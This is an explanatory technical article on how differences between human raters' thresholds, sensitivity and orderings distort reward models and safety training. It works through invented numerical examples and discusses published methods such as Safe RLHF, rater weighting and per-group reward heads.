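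## Training a reward model on pooled judgments

A reward model takes a conversation as input but usually gets no information about the person who rated it. When two raters label similar replies differently, the model can only average the labels or fit the disagreement to differences in the text. What it learns from pooled ratings therefore depends on why the raters differed.

### Different causes, similar labels

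In the next table, two groups of equal size rate the same items, and a reward model learns the share of all raters who flag each item. Both groups have a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0 except where noted in the table.

| Invented example: share of the pool that flags | Mild item (θ = −1) | Middling item (θ = 0) | Severe item (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between the groups | 12% | 50% | 88% |
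| Thresholds of −1 and +1 | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| Slopes of 2 and 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One group sees 2 units more harm in race items: race items | 50% | 74% | 94% |
| The same groups: other items | 12% | 50% | 88% |

When the thresholds are −1 and +1, the strict group flags the middling item 88% of the time and the lenient group flags it 12% of the time. Most raters have a fairly firm view, but the pooled label is 50%, which looks like uncertainty. If everyone judged the item twice, about 21% would change their answer, compared with half if they were all unsure. More ratings of the same kind would only confirm the 50%.

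The rows for different thresholds and different slopes are almost identical, so these pooled labels can't show which difference produced them. With the shift on race items, a mild item about race gets the same label as a middling item about anything else. A reward model can learn this pattern because the topic is visible in the text. It would then predict a 50% flag rate for the mild race item, although one group flags it 12% of the time and the other 88%.

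Pooling can also make raters look less sensitive than they are. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a d′ of 2, but their criteria are −1 and +1. Their hit rates are 98% and 50%, and their false-alarm rates are 50% and 2%. The pooled hit rate is 74% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 26%, which give a d′ of 1.28. If the groups instead shared a criterion of 0 and one of them had a d′ of 1, the pooled d′ would be 1.45. A difference in strictness can therefore lower the pooled d′ more than halving one group's sensitivity would.

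Differences in threshold or slope still leave the items in the right order, because the pooled share of flags rises with harm, but only if both groups rate the same mix of material. Suppose strict raters flag 73% of the items on each of two equally harmful topics, and lenient raters flag 27%. If strict raters supply 80% of the ratings on topic X and 20% of those on topic Y, the pooled flag rates are 64% and 36%, and the reward model will learn to score topic X as more harmful. This could easily happen if a company sends medical conversations to nurses and political ones to a general crowd.

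### What cancels in a comparison

Pairwise judgments avoid part of the problem. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of pairwise choices, sets the log-odds of choosing one item over another to the difference between their scores. If rater j has slope aⱼ and threshold bⱼ and sees extra harm uⱼᵢ in item i, the log-odds of choosing i as more harmful than k are

logit P(i over k) = aⱼ(θᵢ + uⱼᵢ − bⱼ) − aⱼ(θₖ + uⱼₖ − bⱼ) = aⱼ[(θᵢ − θₖ) + (uⱼᵢ − uⱼₖ)]

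As before, the threshold and any uniform shift in perceived harm cancel. The slope does not cancel because it multiplies the whole difference, and a shift that affects only one of the items does not cancel either. In the next table, item i has a harm of 1 and item k has a harm of 0.

| Invented rater | Chooses i as more harmful |
|---|---|
| Slope 2, threshold −1 | 88% |
| Slope 2, threshold +1 | 88% |
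| Slope 1, either threshold | 73% |
| Slope 2, sees 1.5 units less harm in i | 27% |

The rater with a slope of 1 lowers the reward model's confidence in the order, while the rater with the item-specific shift pushes it towards the opposite order. If insensitive raters do most of the comparisons on one topic, the reward differences on that topic will be too small. Training on those rewards will then steer the chatbot away from the worse reply less strongly.

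A developer who has only yes/no ratings can still cancel out a rater's threshold. When one rater flags item i but not item k, the developer records i as more harmful. If the rater's answers are independent, the odds of this result against its reverse follow the same formula, so the threshold cancels. It does not cancel if the two ratings come from different people, since a strict rater may have flagged i and a lenient one passed k.

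### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Comparisons don't show where acceptable replies end, and some training methods need to know. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Their crowdworkers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories. Then they ranked answers to the same prompt by harmlessness, and separately by helpfulness. A "cost model" learns a harm score C from both kinds of safety judgment. For each pair, its loss is

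−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term does not depend on the raters' thresholds, because adding a constant to every cost leaves it unchanged. The other two terms compare each answer's cost with zero. Dai and colleagues describe this as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The raters' thresholds determine where that boundary lies.

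If a share p of the pool calls an answer unsafe, the safe/unsafe terms alone are smallest when C = logit p, so an answer has zero cost when half the pool calls it unsafe. With equal numbers of raters at thresholds −1 and +1, this happens at a harm of 0. If strict raters make up 80% of the pool, it happens at −0.76, even though no rater's judgments have changed. The final training objective keeps the average cost plus a constant d at or below zero. The safety standard therefore depends on which raters the developer recruits as well as on d, which the developer sets openly.

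Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Crowdworkers also made these judgments, so both figures depend on their threshold for calling an answer harmful, but a change in that threshold could hardly explain a fall this large.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the model has to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. This is not a fault in itself, since both costs can be below zero. The paper also objects that the comparisons outweigh the safety labels, because six answers to a prompt produce 15 pairs but only six labels. The loss includes two safe/unsafe terms for every pair, so the labels carry more weight than a count of six suggests. But repeating a label adds no information about the threshold. If a strict person labeled a prompt's answers, the loss repeats that person's threshold in every pair.

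Dropping the labels altogether creates a different problem, because preferences alone don't set a threshold for harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes training a cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss on harmlessness preferences, and treats any cost above zero as harmful. If the model has no other loss, its zero is unrelated to what anyone considers harmful. A guarantee that costs stay below zero would then mean little until someone calibrated the scale with pointwise labels.

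### Removing differences in threshold

When groups differ only in threshold, an analyst can estimate each rater's offset with a Rasch model, subtract it, and train the reward model on each item's estimated harm. But offsets are usually measured from the average rater, so subtracting them adjusts everyone to the average threshold. In the example with thresholds of −1 and +1, that average is 0 if the groups are equally large and −0.6 if 80% of the raters are strict. A rater with the average threshold would flag an item with a harm of −0.3 only 35% of the time in the first case but 65% in the second. A developer who doesn't notice this lets the mix of recruited raters set the safety standard. The cutoff that Kartáč and colleagues used for veterinary advice involves the same choice of standard, because it is based on a typical rater.

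It is safer to separate estimating harm from deciding how much harm is too much. The analyst uses the offsets to put all items on one scale. The developer then chooses an operating threshold, based on how harmful it is to miss harm and to refuse harmless requests, and publishes how it compares with each group's own threshold. Half of the strict group and 2% of the lenient group would flag a reply exactly at an operating threshold of −1, compared with 98% and 50% at a threshold of +1. An estimated offset may also be a uniform difference in perceived harm. Ratings can't distinguish this from a difference in thresholds, so subtracting the offset can discard harm that one group was right to see.

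*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for individual raters after the reward model has been trained. The method predicts rater j's score for a reply as αⱼr + βⱼ, where r is the model's reward and αⱼ and βⱼ are the rater's slope and offset. It then moves each estimate towards the population average, moving it further when the rater has given fewer ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies that people in 75 countries scored from 0 to 100, this reduced the typical error in predicting 1,394 people's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. On PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.7%.

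Offsets alone accounted for most of the improvement in PRISM (7.5%), and slopes alone for only 0.7%. The raters therefore seem to have differed mainly in how high or low they rated overall. The slope here is an imperfect measure of sensitivity because it also depends on how much of the scale a rater uses.

The correction did not change how often the model ordered a pair of replies correctly (68.3%), since an offset and a positive slope can't reverse one person's ordering. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that estimates for people with few ratings are pulled most strongly towards the average, which matters if those people come mainly from underrepresented groups. With three ratings per person, the correction performed worse than no correction, and it began to help at five. Correcting by demographic group would not have been a good substitute, since only gender, of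 the six characteristics tested, had a clear association with the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* had similarly found that choosing a cutoff for each person improved accuracy much more than choosing one for each demographic group. Kumar and colleagues used toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API and looked for the best cutoff for each participant, each of whom had rated 20 comments. The median cutoff was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.37 for the best single cutoff, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement. Among the demographic cutoffs, those by age raised accuracy the most, by 20.6%, while those by race slightly reduced it.

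The 86% figure is inflated. Kumar and colleagues chose the single cutoff to maximize the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment alone. That cutoff's precision of 0.35 and accuracy of 0.37 imply that people objected to only about a third of the comments, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. They also appear to have chosen and scored each personal cutoff on the same 20 comments, which exaggerates its accuracy. For 21.6% of participants, the best cutoff was zero, which flags everything. Some of these people may have been very strict, but others may have disagreed with how Perspective ranked the comments. Perspective's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with participants' ratings, and changing the cutoff can't improve that correlation.

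### Adjusted scores and the ranking of AI systems

Rater adjustments can also affect which AI system appears best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared 19 sources of news summaries, most of them AI models, on ratings of quality rather than harm. T5 had the highest average raw score of the AI systems. The researchers then adjusted for how each rater used the scale and for each rater's severity, a parameter that is higher for raters who give lower quality scores. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers attribute the change to the severe raters who had scored these two models, including one who kept to the middle of the scale.

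This is a good demonstration of what adjustment could do, but weak evidence that the new ranking is correct. Only 371 combinations of article and source had ratings from two or more people. The researchers could not estimate a joint model of all the sources, so they fitted a separate model to each. If each model set average rater severity to zero, comparing their results assumes that every source had equally severe raters on average, which would leave in place the difference the adjustment was meant to remove.

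Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they judged, so a severe rater would have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount, leaving less for the adjustment to correct. A model with no rater parameters also moved one of the human-feedback models to second place among the AI systems, so rater effects did not cause all of the reordering. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

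### Weighting raters by sensitivity

If some raters are careless, the obvious remedy is to give their ratings less weight. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and raters' slopes together from pairwise choices:

P(i over k) = σ(βⱼ(rᵢ − rₖ))

An ideal rater has a slope βⱼ of 1, a rater who chooses at random has a slope of 0, and an "adversarial" worker who reverses the true order has a slope of −1. Information grows with the square of the slope, so a rater with a slope of 0.2 contributes roughly 4% as much information as an ideal rater.

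The gains on real data were small. When 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, weighting raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 79.01% to 79.21%. For judgments of reading difficulty, the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The method helped much more when the researchers added many artificial spammers. Developers who already screen their raters will probably see gains closer to those on real data.

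Harm ratings have no true values to check against, unlike the ages of faces, and a consistent minority can again get low slopes and lose influence. Suppose a minority agrees with the majority about 60% of pairs and orders the other 40% the opposite way. All the pairs differ by 2 units of harm, and everyone follows their own ordering 88% of the time. The minority raters' choices then match the majority's ordering on 58% of pairs, and the model gives them a slope of about 0.15 instead of 1. If they disagreed with the majority about most pairs, their slope would be negative, and the model would treat their choices as evidence for the opposite view.

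*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for avoiding this problem by estimating a separate correct label for each subpopulation. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 and were about as accurate for minority annotators as for the majority. The method works less well when few minority annotators rate an item, because even a little spam can then hide their view.

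Weighting can suppress a minority's judgments even when the dataset doesn't identify raters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and reduces the influence of the few that don't fit the rest. Those may be mistakes, or they may be cases where a smaller group saw harm that others missed.

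Excluding a rater has the same effect as giving their judgments a weight of zero. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common spam filters on subjective tasks and found that real spammers often answer less randomly than honest annotators, for example by always choosing "no". A filter that flags unusual answers can therefore keep the spammers and remove people with minority opinions.

A developer can reduce this danger by measuring each rater's slope against other members of the same group and fixing each group's total weight in advance. Careless raters then lose influence to more consistent members of their own group. If a group's slopes are high when measured against its own ordering but low against the pool's, weighting is the wrong remedy because it would only make the reward model more confident in the majority's view.

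*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses slopes in reward modelling, estimating a difficulty and a slope for each criterion in a scoring rubric. Its model has no parameters for raters, so it would not correct for differences between them.

### The voting rule hidden in pooled preferences

No recalibration can reconcile groups that order items differently. If one group finds reply X worse than Y and another finds the reverse, changing their thresholds or stretching their scales will not remove the disagreement. Someone has to decide how to combine the two orderings, and pooling the comparisons is one way of doing so, even if the developer does not treat it as a decision.

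In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard preference learning on pooled judgments ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule. An item's Borda count is the probability that a rater chooses it over another item, averaged over all the other items. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any item any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the result describes the ranking it pushes a reward model towards.

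In the next table, 60% of raters rank reply X as the most harmful, followed by Y and then Z. The other 40% rank Y first, then Z, then X.

| Invented example: share who find the reply more harmful | Than X | Than Y | Than Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model would rank Y as the most harmful reply, although 60% of raters think X is worse. If Z were not in the data, X would come first. The model's ranking of X and Y therefore depends on which other replies the developer included. Raters also have a reason to misreport their views. If everyone in the majority falsely ranked Y last, Y's count would fall to 40%, and X would come first with 60%.

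Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a fifth of raters recognise a slur in one reply and see 10 units of harm, while the rest see none, and everyone sees 1 unit in a reply that is merely rude. The reply with the slur has the higher average harm, at 2 units, but 80% of raters would judge the rude reply worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average harm from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pointwise ratings keep some of this information, but they again depend on each rater's threshold.

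Pooling preserves the ordering of items when raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every item. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition, but a group of raters that sees extra harm in one topic violates it.

### Representing different orderings

One way to handle an item-specific shift is to estimate and remove it. BARP, a ranking method included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), estimates each evaluator's bias towards one group of items and ranks the items without it. This makes sense in its example of hiring, where an evaluator might favour men over equally qualified women. Applying the same correction to harm ratings would mean treating a rater group's extra concern about racist replies as a mistake. BARP also can't detect a bias that all the evaluators share, because that bias becomes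 part of the items' estimated scores.

The alternative is to keep the orderings separate and combine them by an explicit rule. A reward model can share most of its layers between groups but have a separate output, or head, for each. In the next example, 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. Group A flags a racist joke 20% of the time and group B flags it 80% of the time. Both groups flag a piece of careless medical advice 55% of the time.

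| Invented example: rule for combining the heads | Racist joke | Medical advice | Judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every rater | 32% | 55% | Medical advice |
| Equal weight for both groups | 50% | 55% | Medical advice |
| Jury with three-quarters of its members from group B | 65% | 55% | Racist joke |
| The more concerned group decides | 80% | 55% | Racist joke |

The jury comes from jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how individual annotators would label an item. A developer can then specify who sits on the jury, for example by giving more seats to people the content targets. Letting the more concerned group decide protects minorities best, but it also lets any group veto content, and estimation errors in small groups will cause needless refusals. The ratings can't determine which rule is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*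 (2026), a review of the statistics, similarly argues that the hardest problem is deciding what to estimate, rather than fitting a richer model.

Separate heads require a record of who made each judgment. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal hidden types of annotator. For example, half the raters might rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X. Alternatively, half might rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits 50–50 in both cases. Rankings of all three replies would distinguish the two cases, as would several comparisons from each identified rater.

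If a dataset has no rater identities, a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one, can at least show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on preference data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, with no label showing which criterion each rater had used. They then compared models on pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of the pairs. A distributional model did so in 13% when each reply was scored by the bottom of its predicted range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

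The improvement came from the cautious rule, because the same distributional model ranked the harmful reply higher in 32% of pairs when it used average scores. The experiment also mixed two instructions rather than two groups of people. With groups, a wide range of scores could mean that the groups disagree or that the raters were careless, and the cautious rule would penalize replies in both cases.

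### Fine-tuning on different groups' ratings

Few experiments have tested how differences between groups of raters affect a chatbot trained on their feedback. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on five-point scales. They then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. GPT-4o mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

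| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Difference in the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's feedback.

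Different rating thresholds could explain the pattern. Women rated the replies as more toxic than men did, and Black and conservative raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness than White and liberal raters. A group that readily calls replies emotionally aware will approve more mediocre ones, so a model trained on its feedback has less to improve on. But the groups may have preferred different replies, which average scores can't show. The results also depend on GPT-4o mini as the reference, so they don't show that one group's feedback is better. Black raters, for example, might have preferred the models trained on their own feedback.

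Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging each reply's ratings by 0.229, and taking the majority vote by 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, since keeping every rating provides 5,475 training examples for 1,761 replies, and raters fully agreed on only about 15% of replies. But averaging and majority voting both leave one label per reply, and averaging still did much better. This suggests that the degree of concern matters, unless many replies had no majority and dropped out.

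None of these approaches kept track of who disagreed, so the models still learned a single compromise. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than yes/no ratings did (0.242 against 0.198), which is a reason to collect graded scores even when the final decision is yes or no.

### From diagnosis to training choice

The right way to train depends on the diagnosis, and a remedy for one cause can do damage when the real cause is another.

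| What the analysis finds | Training choice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Groups rated different material, with too little overlap to compare them | Collect shared ratings first, or train on pairs judged by the same rater | The model learns differences between raters as differences between topics |
| Same ordering, different general level | Use pairs, or remove offsets from pointwise ratings, then choose and publish an operating threshold | The average rater's threshold becomes the standard by default, or the correction removes harm that one group really perceives |
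| Same ordering, different use of the scale | Estimate thresholds for each rater before turning scores into labels | Raters with few ratings get unreliable corrections |
| Low sensitivity, with inconsistent repeats and little agreement within the group | Weight ratings by information, with each group's total weight fixed | Without fixed totals, the group loses its influence |
| Low sensitivity only against an outside reference | Treat it as a different ordering | Weighting silences a consistent minority |
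| Different orderings, under a written policy meant to settle them | Clarify the policy, retrain the raters and collect new labels | The policy may overlook harm that one group recognises |
| Different orderings, with no agreed standard | Train a head for each group and publish the rule for combining them | The heads hide disagreement within groups, and every rule favours someone |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Keep rater identities, train a model under each explanation and compare their behaviour | Choosing the most convenient explanation |
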